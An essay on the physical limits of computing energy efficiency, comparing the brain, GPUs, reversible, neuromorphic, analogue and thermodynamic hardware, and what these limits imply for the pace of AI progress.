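Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived the limit in 1961. Suppose a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1, with equal probability. Erasing it means resetting it to 0 whatever it held before, so the cell has two possible states beforehand and only one afterwards. Entropy, which measures how many states a system could be in, equals k ln W for W equally likely states, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Erasure therefore lowers the cell's entropy from k ln 2 to zero. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, which gives

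Q ≥ kT ln 2

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, that is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A 1929 thought experiment by the physicist Leo Szilard suggests why erasing a bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. As IISER Kolkata's *The Physics of Forgetting* describes it, a box holds a single gas molecule. An operator slides in a partition, notes which side the molecule is on, and lets the molecule push the partition outwards, which turns kT ln 2 of heat into work. To use the box again, the operator has to erase the note. If erasing it released less than kT ln 2, the full cycle would turn heat into work with no other effect, which the second law forbids. *Landauer's Principle* (2016) describes the result as "somewhat disputed", but experiments have supported it. According to Gnomon Chronicles' *Landauer's principle (nonfiction)*, a French and German team first measured the heat from erasing a single bit in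 2012.

A synaptic operation uses about 0.03 to 0.3 picojoules (3 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules), which is 10⁷ to 10⁸ times the limit of 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A 4-bit operation on a Rubin chip uses about 0.05 picojoules, about 2 × 10⁷ times the limit.

These ratios compare the energy of a whole operation with the energy of erasing one bit, although an operation usually erases several. Estimates of how much efficiency can still improve depend heavily on the number of bits erased per operation. *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* put computers only three orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit and predicted that AI progress might stall once they reached it. A commenter on the post checked this against a games console that does 10¹³ FLOP/s on 200 watts. At the limit, 200 watts would be enough for nearly 10²³ erasures a second, or 10¹⁰ for each FLOP. A gap of only three orders of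 magnitude would require something like a million erasures per FLOP, which the commenter found excessive. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes about ten, because multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result erases 8 bits, and intermediate steps erase a few more.

Estimates of the minimum energy can also count too few bit erasures. Chicago Booth, a business school, describes a study that treats a token as 12 bits and so puts the minimum energy for producing one at 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, about 50 quintillion times less than chips use now. That figure covers erasing the finished token but not the computation needed to choose it. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters uses 140 billion FLOP per token. If each operation took ten bit erasures, the minimum would be 4 × 10⁻⁹ joules per token, 100 billion times higher than the study's figure.

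### Speed and reliability

A computer can reach kT ln 2 only by working infinitely slowly or by making useless errors. Heat constantly jostles the parts of any device. If an energy barrier E separates a 0 from a 1, the chance that heat carries the bit over it at any one opportunity is about

p ≈ e^(−E/kT)

With a barrier of only kT ln 2, the chance of an error is one half. A chip with 10 billion transistors that each switch a billion times a second needs an error rate of 10⁻²⁵ per switch to make only one error about every 12 days. That requires a barrier of 58 kT, about 80 times the Landauer limit.

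Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, similarly add one to two orders of magnitude for reliability. (CMOS is the standard technology for making chips.) They also point out that a device doesn't have to turn the barrier's energy into heat. Ordinary chips do because they discharge their transistors abruptly, but a different design could recover most of that energy. The same issue came up over DaemonicSigil's *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*, which works through the physics. Cannell objected that the calculation averaged over many erasures, and challenged DaemonicSigil to design a way to erase one particular bit reliably at close to the minimum energy.

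Ho and colleagues estimate how energy-efficient chips that do discharge abruptly could become. A bare 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in each operation. Real chips need many more for control. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it does per clock cycle. Wires are harder to improve than transistors. Their capacitance has stayed near 2 picofarads per centimetre for one or two decades, and better insulation could cut it by a factor of four at most. Taking transistors, wires and leakage together, Ho and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, which is about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips, with a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

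| Event | Energy (joules) | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at 310 K | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| Reliable switch in an ideal ordinary chip | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ to 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 13 to 130 |
| Switching a state-of-the-art transistor | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10,000 |
| 4-bit operation at the estimated ceiling for ordinary chips | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 70,000 |
| 4-bit operation on a Rubin chip, peak | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 17 million |
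| Synaptic operation | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 10 to 100 million |

By these figures, Rubin is about 235 times below the ceiling, and the brain is about 140 to 1,400 times below it. At the 40% annual improvement that Epoch AI estimates, chips would take about 16 years to reach the ceiling. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that IBM's newest manufacturing process is up to 70% more efficient than the one it announced in 2021. Reaching the ceiling would take about ten such steps. Better design can also raise efficiency without changing the transistors. In November 2026, Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) presented a general-purpose processor that AI systems had designed from start to finished layout, with 4.59 times the performance per watt of a modern processor core.

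### Cannell's argument that the brain is near the limit

By contrast, Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the practical limit for a machine of its size that uses no exotic technology. He models every computer as a set of tiles about a nanometre across, roughly the size of a molecule, and assumes that each tile needs some minimum energy for every bit it handles.

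On this view, a wire is a row of tiles that pass a bit along. Cannell puts the minimum energy for a reliable signal at about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) per tile, or about 100 femtojoules per bit over a millimetre, which is a million tiles. Weaker signals with elaborate error correction might reduce this to 10 femtojoules. Real wires on chips fall in the same range, which Cannell takes as strong support for his model. He then applies the model to the brain's axons and dendrites (a neuron's input branches), which total about a million kilometres and carry an average of 10 bits a second. They would need between 0.1 and 1 watt.

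Cannell uses a different calculation for synapses. A synapse uses many charged particles to multiply an incoming signal by the synapse's own strength. The result is noisy because, at the brain's 70 millivolts, a single charge would end up in the wrong state at least 6% of the time. Using more particles averages out the noise, but each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many. Cannell estimates that 8-bit precision needs about 100,000 particles at 0.1 electronvolts each. For 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second, that comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.

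The two minimums add up to between 0.2 and 2 watts. Cannell puts the brain's actual power at 10 watts, which is five times the upper figure, but the more usual estimate of 20 watts is 100 times the lower one. Even on his own assumptions, one order of magnitude is a fairly favourable reading of the gap.

Cannell also explains why the brain is so slow. If energy per operation is already near its minimum, a machine can run faster only by using more power or having less memory. Cannell calculates that a brain-like computer that used 10 watts at 1,000 cycles a second would use 10 kilowatts at a million cycles and 10 megawatts at a billion. A GPU instead uses a similar amount of power to read a small memory very quickly. Cannell thinks a large memory is more useful to a learner, because the learner has to store what it has experienced. Making the brain smaller would shorten its wires, but a brain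 a tenth as wide with the same power would have to shed 100 times as much heat through each square centimetre of its surface.

### The replies

In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a prize for checking these claims. The strongest objections concerned wires. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, the physicist Steven Byrnes (2023) rejects the idea that a wire copies a bit at each tile. Copying uses energy because it reduces the possible states of two cells from four (00, 01, 10 or 11) to two (00 or 11). But when a circuit raises the voltage at one end of a short wire over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage rises along the whole wire almost simultaneously. Neighbouring stretches never hold different values, so no states merge and Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy loss.

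Byrnes attributes the energy loss in wires to capacitance. Charging a wire to change its voltage takes energy equal to its capacitance times the square of the voltage (CV²). With the capacitance that Ho and colleagues give and the 500 millivolts that Byrnes uses, that is 50 femtojoules per millimetre, or 25 per bit on average, because the wire changes voltage only about half the time. Ordinary circuit theory therefore gives the same answer as Cannell's tile model, so the match with real chips doesn't favour either. Cannell's theory implies that this energy is close to the minimum possible, whereas Byrnes's implies that a lower voltage would reduce it. Transistors need 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but the wire itself could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts, which would cut the loss by a factor of roughly a million.

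To get there, engineers would need billions of tiny voltage converters or a new kind of switch. Byrnes lists several candidate switches, including mechanical contacts and transistors that rely on quantum tunnelling, and some work in the laboratory. He doesn't expect any of them in commercial chips soon.

A commenter called spxtr tested Cannell's bound on a real cable, in a calculation that *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces. Send 1 watt of signal into 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable at 5 gigahertz. About 94 milliwatts arrive and 906 milliwatts turn into heat. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the most information that a channel can carry:

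C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here B is the bandwidth, 5 gigahertz, S is the received power, and N is the thermal noise power, about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ watts. The capacity is 160 gigabits per second. Dividing 906 milliwatts by that rate and by 100,000 millimetres gives about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which is nearly 200 times lower than Cannell's lower figure of 10 femtojoules.

Real equipment doesn't reach the theorem's ceiling, but ordinary links also seem to beat the bound. Signal Integrity Journal's *How Interconnects Work* gives the power going into a copper link on a circuit board as 10 to 20 milliwatts and includes an example link that carries 112 gigabits per second. If such a link were 10 centimetres long, it would use 1 to 2 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. The conductors in both examples are far thicker than the microscopic wires inside a chip, so neither example shows that those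 wires could do as well. Cannell's essay exempts optical and superconducting links, but both examples use plain metal at ordinary temperatures, so the bound can't be a general law about wires.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could improve extremely fast, made a simpler objection in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. Sending one impulse across a synapse takes about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules, and the cell then has to pump thousands of ions back out. These steps are all irreversible, so he couldn't see how the process could be even within a factor of 1,000 of the limit. Cannell answered that the large number of particles gives the synapse its precision. This answer depends on his assumption that the precision is 8 bits. At the 4.7 bits that Olin-Ammentorp uses, the same rule requires about 700 particles instead of 65,000, and the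 minimum energy falls by a factor of about 100. Cannell argues in the essay that a few very precise synapses dominate the total and that learning needs more precision than recall. He may be right, but his result then depends on how precise synapses are, which nobody has measured across the whole brain.

Gietelink Oldenziel had found Cannell's case convincing enough to give a talk on it, but the exchange left him much more sceptical. He still thought many of the points about design trade-offs were sensible, and wrote that they continued to shape his view of future hardware. That seems fair. The trade-off between speed and memory holds for any machine with a fixed energy per operation, whether or not that energy is near a physical minimum. The claim that the brain is within a factor of ten of the minimum has much less support.

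### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle go below it. Ordinary logic gates erase information constantly. For example, an AND gate outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so when the output is 0, the inputs can't be recovered from it, as IEEE's *Reversible Computing* explains. A reversible computer avoids this erasure because each output corresponds to exactly one input.

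Landauer considered this a dead end, because the machine would have to record every step and would soon fill its memory. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) describes the solution that Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett found in 1973. The machine computes an answer, copies it, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the working memory to its original state without erasing it. This takes twice as long, though in 1989 Bennett showed how to reduce the extra time by using a little more memory.

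The circuits have to change too. When a chip connects a wire straight to its power supply, charge rushes in across a large voltage difference and gives off heat. If the supply voltage rises gradually, the difference stays small and so does the heat, and the circuit can return most of the energy to the supply afterwards. Engineers call this adiabatic operation. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a design tool for such circuits, reports that halving the speed roughly halves the energy per operation. A chip at half speed also does half as many operations per second, so its power falls to about a quarter. Hannah Earley, co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that two such chips can do the work of one full-speed chip at half the power. This suits AI, which already divides its work among many chips, but the buyer pays for twice as much hardware.

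Reversible computing has other drawbacks. *RENESIS* notes that when an adiabatic gate does erase a bit, it loses the full CV², thousands of times more than kT ln 2. Designers therefore have to add wires and steps to avoid erasing anything. Cannell also expects reversible machines to accumulate errors, since correcting an error means erasing it.

Vaire has built the most advanced reversible chip so far. In an August 2025 test, its Ice River chip used about 30% less energy than a conventional chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Earlier that year, Kahn (2025) reported that the company hoped to halve the electricity many computations need. Earley told eeNews Europe that Vaire deliberately kept the logic on its first chip simple, using mostly adders and shift registers. The company's chips were still proofs of concept in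 April 2026, according to Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*. A 30% saving is tiny compared with the 200-fold improvement that may still be possible for ordinary chips, so for now reversible computing matters more as evidence that the limit isn't final.

Superconducting circuits come closer to the theoretical limits. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes a circuit that recycles 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting memory that flips a bit with an estimated five times the minimum energy, but at −269°C. That minimum, the Landauer limit, is about 70 times lower at that temperature than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator would use about 70 joules to remove each joule of heat, which cancels the gain, and real refrigerators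 use more.

### Bits per joule

All these figures measure energy per step, not energy per result. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi propose measuring intelligence in bits per joule, with one measure for learning and one for control. The first is how many bits of structure in its environment a system takes in and keeps per joule. The second is how many bits of influence its actions have over what it later senses, also per joule. For a system that reuses its memory, the Landauer limit caps learning at about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature.

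One example compares two small language models, of 410 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on the same text. The larger model predicts a test text better, so a computer using its predictions could store each token in 2.98 bits instead of 3.44. That saves 4.5 × 10⁸ bits over a billion tokens. Training the larger model took about 4.4 × 10⁹ joules more, so the saving was about 0.1 bits per extra joule, more than 21 orders of magnitude below the cap.

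That number depends on the length of the test, which is arbitrary. Over a trillion tokens the same two models would score 100 bits per joule, because the saving grows with each token and the training energy doesn't. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore ask researchers to state the test, the baseline and the speed as well as the boundary. With those fixed, researchers could use the measure to compare two models, or perhaps a model and a person who had read the same text. They can't yet use it to tell how near either is to a physical limit on intelligence.

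### From efficiency to the speed of AI progress

Cannell studied the brain's efficiency mainly to predict what happens after AI reaches human level. Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems at an accelerating pace. *Brain Efficiency* argues that if the brain were six orders of magnitude from the practical limits, hardware could improve a millionfold after matching it. That would take perhaps two decades at the usual pace, and AI might make it happen much faster. If the brain is already near the limits, hardware that matches it will have little room left to improve, so hardware progress would contribute little to an intelligence explosion.

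The argument depends on three claims: the brain is near the physical limits, chips will have little room left to improve when they match it, and further gains in capability require more efficient hardware. The evidence for the first claim is weak. As for the second, chips already match the brain in operations per joule at their peak rates, and under Ho and colleagues' ceiling they could still become about 200 times more efficient. That is much less than a million, so Cannell may be right that hardware efficiency alone can't cause a very large intelligence explosion unless reversible computing or something equally unconventional succeeds.

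The third is the most doubtful. One participant in the prize discussion accepted nearly all of Cannell's technical claims and still thought they fell far short of ruling out an explosion. A brain has to run on 20 watts, but a company can give a machine a thousand times as much. Byrnes argued in the same discussion that the electricity for such a machine would still cost less per hour than his local minimum wage, and that the world would run out of GPUs long before it ran out of power for them. Cannell replied that all the world's power, which he put at under 5 terawatts, could run only 250 million machines at 20 kilowatts each. That would limit the number of machines, but the limit is far off.

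Forethought estimates in a research note that better software could be equivalent to a 10¹²-fold increase in computing, compared with about 10² for improvements to chips of the present kind and 10⁶ for chips near the Landauer limit. Building more chips with the energy available on Earth could add a further factor of 10⁵. The software figure starts from an estimate that a person learns everything they know with about 10²⁴ FLOP, 100,000 times less than Forethought projected for training GPT-6. Forethought then adds four to ten orders of magnitude on the grounds that the brain is far from an ideal learner, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution searched blindly. Forethought calls the note rough, and the added orders of magnitude are largely guesswork.

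In the 2023 prize discussion, Cannell questioned Yudkowsky's claim that software could improve enormously, arguing that evolution had worked on the brain's learning algorithms for as long as on its hardware, which it made efficient. That argument concerns improvement beyond the brain, but current AI systems still need far more text than a person does to learn a language. Cannell estimated in 2022 that anyone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train about 1,000 brain-sized agents on about 1,000 GPUs, in a month or less, for roughly $1 million. If he is right, a single discovery about learning could suddenly change what AI can do on existing chips.

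## Hardware that borrows from the brain

Other engineers want to change the chips themselves by copying the features that seem to make the brain efficient. On small tasks with one input at a time, their chips sometimes use 20 or 30 times less energy than ordinary ones. Most of that advantage disappears when the ordinary chip can work on many inputs at once, which is how data centres run large models.

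### What the brain does differently

Besides keeping its memory where it computes, the brain saves energy by sending few signals. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that a neuron with 6,000 synapses receives about 4,200 impulses a second but fires only once every 1.4 seconds, because its excitatory and inhibitory inputs nearly cancel out. Each impulse uses energy at thousands of synapses, so a low firing rate saves a lot of energy. *Energy-efficient thinking* (2025), from the Frankfurt research institute FIAS, describes how neurons can also save energy by passing on only what other neurons failed to predict.

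Brain activity is also event-driven, meaning that a synapse works when an impulse arrives, not at every tick of a clock. The brain's signals are partly analogue. A neuron adds up its inputs as charge collects on its membrane, while a digital chip switches many transistors to get the same sum. The analogue sum is noisy, but synapses aren't very precise anyway.

The brain's wiring is three-dimensional, whereas chips are mostly flat. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an estimate that energy use grows with the square of the number of neurons in flat, densely connected chips, but only linearly in brains. Part of the difference must come from the brain's sparse connections. Doubling the neurons in every layer of a dense network quadruples the connections, while a neuron in a larger brain can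 keep roughly the same number of connections.

The brain has no separate training phase. It changes mainly the synapses involved in an experience and can use what it has learned immediately. Training a language model, by contrast, adjusts all of its parameters.

In a *Current Biology* review, *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) group the brain's energy-saving principles under architecture, signalling and learning. They add one that engineers often overlook, the brain's steady use of energy. They suggest that "rest-like" background activity prepares the brain to respond using less energy. This is hard to reconcile with the usual engineering ideal of a chip that uses almost no energy while idle.

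### Digital neuromorphic chips

A digital neuromorphic chip consists of many small cores. Each core has its own memory, which stores the state of some neurons and the weights (connection strengths) of the synapses leading into them. When a neuron fires, its core sends a short message to every core that contains one of its targets. Those cores look up the weights and add them to the targets' simulated voltages.

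SpiNNaker2, developed in Dresden and Manchester, has 152 such cores and draws between 0.24 and 2.2 watts. In *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026) ran single layers of neural networks on it and on two NVIDIA products: the A100 (a data-centre chip from 2020) and the Jetson Orin Nano (a small module for robots and cameras). The table lists two of their results alongside tests of Loihi 2, Intel's neuromorphic chip. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model with 370 million parameters in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, and *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) covers removing noise from audio. Energy is in millijoules (mJ, thousandths of a joule).

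| Task | Neuromorphic chip | Conventional chip |
|---|---|---|
| One input through a fully connected layer | SpiNNaker2: 0.064 mJ | A100: 1.3 mJ |
| Many inputs through a large layer | SpiNNaker2: 17 mJ | A100: 4.2 mJ |
| Writing text, per token, one user | Loihi 2: 405 mJ | H100: about 10,000 mJ |
| Reading a 16,000-token text, per token | Loihi 2: 3.7 mJ | H100: 0.9 mJ |
| Denoising audio, one step at a time | Loihi 2: 1.1 mJ | Jetson: 37 mJ |
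| Denoising audio, ten steps at a time | Loihi 2: 1.1 mJ | Jetson: 3.7 mJ |

The neuromorphic chip has a large advantage when the conventional chip has to process inputs one at a time. When the conventional chip can group them, the neuromorphic chip loses or keeps a much smaller lead. The A100 drew over 100 watts even for the smallest layer, so on small jobs it wastes most of its energy. In the H100 row, the chip used about 10,000 times as much energy per token to write one token after another as to read a long text with the same model.

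The Loihi 2 figures for language are estimates from a preliminary version, and the H100 is a much larger chip than such a small model needs. Loihi 2 used about half as much energy per token as a Jetson running similar models. One of those models, Qwen2 with 500 million parameters, averaged 51% on a set of language tests, while the model designed for Loihi 2 averaged 40%. In the audio test, the Jetson used 32-bit numbers and Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights, so a better-optimised Jetson program would probably narrow the gap.

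Neuromorphic chips seem to save energy mainly by moving less data, not by multiplying more efficiently. Scholze and colleagues list SpiNNaker2 at 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule and the Jetson at 2.7 trillion. IBM's NorthPole, which keeps memory beside its arithmetic units but doesn't use impulses, also reaches 2.7 trillion. Yet Patel and Singh report that NorthPole is up to five times as energy-efficient as an H100 at recognising images.

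The energy advantage of neuromorphic chips also depends on how much of the system is counted. *End-to-End Radar and Communication Modulation Recognition with Neuromorphic Computing* (2026) compares a neuromorphic chip called the KA200 with an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a graphics card for games, at identifying types of radio signal. The KA200 drew 0.36 watts more when working than when idle, against 7.9 watts for the graphics card. Counting only that extra power, and allowing for speed, the KA200 used 32 times less energy per signal. But it also drew 11 watts while idle, and with that included the advantage falls to a factor of four. Moving data on and off a chip can reduce the advantage further. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), the SpiNNaker2 chip used less energy than a GPU for computation, but 10 to 100 times more for communicating with the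 rest of the system.

Many published energy savings were not measured on a neuromorphic chip. In *SpikeBill*, Oh and Lee (2026) surveyed 17 recent papers on large spiking networks, which communicate by impulses, and found that none had measured energy on neuromorphic hardware. Most of the papers estimated it by counting operations and multiplying by 0.9 pJ, the energy of one addition on an old manufacturing process. Oh and Lee simulated three of the networks running on chips like Loihi 2 and got energy figures 30 to 78 times higher than the published ones. However, the simulation's energy values for Loihi 2 rest on a single calibration, and it underestimated the power of one real audio program by a factor of at least 11. Correcting that kind of error would make the published savings look worse.

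The main reason for the gap is that each impulse reaching a synapse makes the chip read a weight from memory, which takes about 23 pJ even when the memory is in the same core. That is 80 to 800 times what a synaptic operation uses in the brain. A Rubin chip uses about 0.3 pJ for a multiplication and an addition together at its 8-bit peak, or 2 pJ at the sustained rate that Sharma assumes. A chip like Loihi 2 would therefore have to skip all but one in 80 operations to use no more energy than a conventional chip running at its peak, or all but one in 12 at the sustained rate.

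Even large neuromorphic machines use far more power per synapse than the brain. Darwin Monkey, a Chinese machine with 960 neuromorphic chips, simulates 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses on about 2,000 watts, according to Patel and Singh. At the same power per synapse, a machine with the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would need 2 megawatts. Neuromorphic chips seem much better suited to devices that are idle most of the time. Speck, which combines a camera sensor with a processor, draws 0.7 to 15 milliwatts in typical vision tasks, according to *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026).

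### Analogue computing in memory

Analogue in-memory chips avoid reading the weights at all. Each memory cell stores a weight as its conductance, a measure of how easily it lets current through. The chip applies the inputs as voltages, and each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance. All the cells in a column feed the same wire, so the current in wire j is

Iⱼ = Σᵢ Gᵢⱼ Vᵢ

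where Vᵢ is input i and Gᵢⱼ is the weight connecting it to output j. The physics of the circuit does all the multiplications and additions at once. A converter then measures each current and turns it into a digital number.

The main obstacle for large models has been capacity. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, November 2026) presents a prototype from IBM and Micron that uses flash memory, the kind in phones and memory sticks, which manufacturers build in tall stacks of layers. It holds about 5 million weights per square millimetre. At that density, the 70 billion weights of the larger Llama 3 model would take up about 140 square centimetres, compared with a square metre at the density of a chip that IBM presented in 2023. Only one layer of a stack computes at a time in the prototype, so the extra capacity doesn't make it faster.

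The prototype does 4.2 trillion operations per joule. Rubin's 8-bit peak is 7 trillion per joule for a whole site. Rubin needs large batches to get near that peak, whereas the flash chip's weights stay in place even for a single user. Narayanan and colleagues compare their chip only with other in-memory chips, some of which reach about 20 trillion. These analogue figures all cover the memory array and the circuits around it, not a complete computer.

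Noise limits the chip to the equivalent of 3-bit or 4-bit weights. On a standard test that sorts small pictures into 10 categories, an 11-million-weight network scored 96.0% on the chip and 96.4% in ordinary software. With 100 categories, the gap grew from 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. Language models are also vulnerable to noise. In *Demonstration of transformer based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference*, Mackin and Rasch ran a small language model with 7.1 million distinct weights on an analogue chip, and its average score was 1.8% below the digital version's. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) report in *Analog Foundation Models* that ordinary LLMs can't match 4-bit digital performance on such hardware without adaptation.

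### Thermodynamic computers and living neurons

Heat is a nuisance in an ordinary chip because it flips bits. Thermodynamic computers use it as a free source of randomness. Engineers build a circuit in which each possible answer x corresponds to a state with energy E(x), and let thermal noise move the circuit from state to state. It then visits each state with a probability proportional to

e^(−E(x)/kT)

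so likely answers are those with low energy. This could suit AI models that generate images or estimate uncertainty, since they need huge numbers of random samples.

The hardware is still at an early stage. *Thermodynamic computing system for AI applications* (Melanson and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine built from eight coupled circuits that could draw random samples and invert small matrices. The American company Extropic estimated in 2025 that its design could match a GPU on a simple image-generation test with about 10,000 times less energy, but it analysed a proposed system and did not measure a working one. *Bio-inspired Learning and Decision-Making with Probabilistic In-Memory Computing Hardware* (2026) reports that its energy-based model runs over 1,000 times faster on an analogue processor than on data-centre chips, but this result also comes from a model of the processor.

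Some laboratories use real neurons, grown from stem cells on a grid of electrodes that stimulates the cells and records their impulses. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs connected a culture of about 800,000 neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. The cells received predictable signals when they hit the ball and random ones when they missed, and their rallies became longer. The researchers compared the culture with controls that lacked this feedback, but they did not compare it with a chip.

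Cortical Labs started selling the CL1, a self-contained unit with living neurons, in 2025. The company has said that a rack of 30 uses 850 to 1,000 watts, or about 30 watts per unit. Each unit uses more power than a whole human brain, with a tiny fraction of the neurons, because it also has to run electronics and keep the cells alive. At least at this scale, computing with living neurons therefore doesn't match the brain's energy efficiency.

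### Mortal computation

Cultured neurons also die within months, and nobody can copy what they have learned into a new culture. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described a similar problem for machines in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). A digital model can run on any suitable computer because the hardware follows its instructions exactly, so it survives the loss of any particular chip. This exactness takes energy, since every transistor has to switch reliably. Hinton proposed giving up exactness and having each machine learn to use its own irregular analogue parts. Such a machine might run a trillion parameters on a few watts, but its weights would be useless in a machine with different irregularities. Hinton called this *mortal computation* because the machine's knowledge would be lost when its hardware failed.

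Copying matters for learning as well as survival. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each study different data and then combine the changes to their weights. Mortal machines would have to teach one another slowly, by example, as people do, with the student learning to imitate the teacher's answers. Olin-Ammentorp puts the information rate of human speech at around 10 bits per second. At that rate, reciting the 16-bit weights of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 would take about 3,500 years.

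Today's analogue chips fall somewhere in between. IBM's engineers train a network digitally, then adjust the flash cells one by one until their conductances are close to the right values. If a chip breaks, the digital original remains. But these chips need calibration circuits, and they make errors that a machine trained on its own parts might learn to work around. Hinton has argued in lectures since 2023 that digital computation is the better choice where energy is cheap, because digital models can share much more of what they learn. The case for mortal machines is strongest where power is very scarce and each device can learn its own job, as in a small robot.

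### Why GPUs still run the large models

Toyoizumi and colleagues want engineers to take principles from the brain, but not to imitate biology for its own sake. Olin-Ammentorp agrees that brains have more to teach, but thinks many engineers have concentrated on the wrong lesson, analogue multiplication. Chip companies are rapidly making digital multiplication more efficient, which has reduced the advantage of analogue multipliers, and the converters at their inputs and outputs also use a lot of energy. He sees more promise in dense, cheap memory, learning within the device, and circuits that seldom convert between analogue and digital. Flash wears out with repeated rewriting, so he would use it for long-term knowledge and store recent experience in more durable memory.

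The measurements mostly support him. The gains come from leaving weights in place, and the flash prototype is a step towards the memory he describes. There is also some evidence on learning, as Scholze and colleagues report that SpiNNaker2 needed 31% as much energy per training step as an NVIDIA RTX 4070 for one small spiking network. But learning within the device isn't always desirable. Olin-Ammentorp points out that malicious users could undo the safety training of a public chatbot that kept learning from them.

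For large models, GPUs have an advantage in memory as well as in batching. Loihi 2 has 31 megabytes on each chip, so holding 70 billion 8-bit weights would take about 2,300 chips and 3 to 6 kilowatts. A single H200 GPU can hold them on 700 watts. Software is also a barrier. The leading models consist largely of dense matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well, and spiking models that skip much of this work gain little on a GPU. In *SymbolicLight V1* (2026), a spiking model with 194 million parameters used roughly three times as much energy per token as a conventional model of similar size on the same GPU. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) notes that nearly all of the hundreds of billions of dollars invested in AI each year goes to transformers, the architecture behind most LLMs, on dense digital hardware. Rival designs therefore have far less money for the software and manufacturing that would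 make them competitive.

The largest language model in the neuromorphic and analogue tests described here has 370 million parameters. A convincing test would run a current model with tens of billions of parameters on both the new hardware and the latest GPUs. Both systems would have to give equally good answers with the same delay, and the experimenters would measure all the electricity used per token, including idle power, cooling and the host computer. The GPUs should run at their most efficient batch size. A separate test with one user would show which machine is better for a robot or a phone.

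## The energy cost of a finished task

Such tests would still compare one machine with another. Comparing machines with people requires knowing how much energy each uses to finish a task, such as writing a page of prose, answering a question correctly or producing a working program. A well-run language model uses less energy to write a page of plain text than the brain of a human writer does. Long programming jobs are harder to judge because estimates of the machine's energy use differ by a factor of 25 and failed attempts have to be counted.

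### Joules per word

Olin-Ammentorp's figure of 6 joules per spoken word is based on the median rate of 200 words a minute. Most people speak 100 to 300 words a minute, which gives a range of 4 to 12 joules per word.

Olin-Ammentorp took public measurements of the energy per token for 12 language models on NVIDIA's H100 and B200 chips. He doubled them, assuming two tokens per word, and found that the models used less energy per word than human speakers. He reports that the difference is statistically significant, but this means little because he assumed the spread of speaking rates instead of sampling it.

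The energy used per word depends on batching, which means processing several users' requests at once. In the earlier example, an H200 chip took 29 milliseconds to read the 70 billion parameters of Llama 3. At its full 700 watts, it uses 20 joules in that time. With one user, that is 20 joules per token or 41 per word, about seven times what the speaker's brain uses. With seven users at once, the chip uses roughly as much energy per word as the brain. If the rest of the data centre is included, at the ratio of 1.7 that Google's engineers found, matching the brain takes about a dozen users. A busy online service can easily batch that many requests, but a model on someone's own computer usually has only one user.

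Speech is a more doubtful choice of unit. Olin-Ammentorp concedes that this choice treats language as necessary for effective thought, though people can think without words and can talk without much thought. Careful writing is also far slower than talking. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, assume that authors write about 300 words an hour, roughly Mark Twain's output. At that rate each word takes 12 seconds and the brain uses 240 joules, 40 times as much as for a spoken word.

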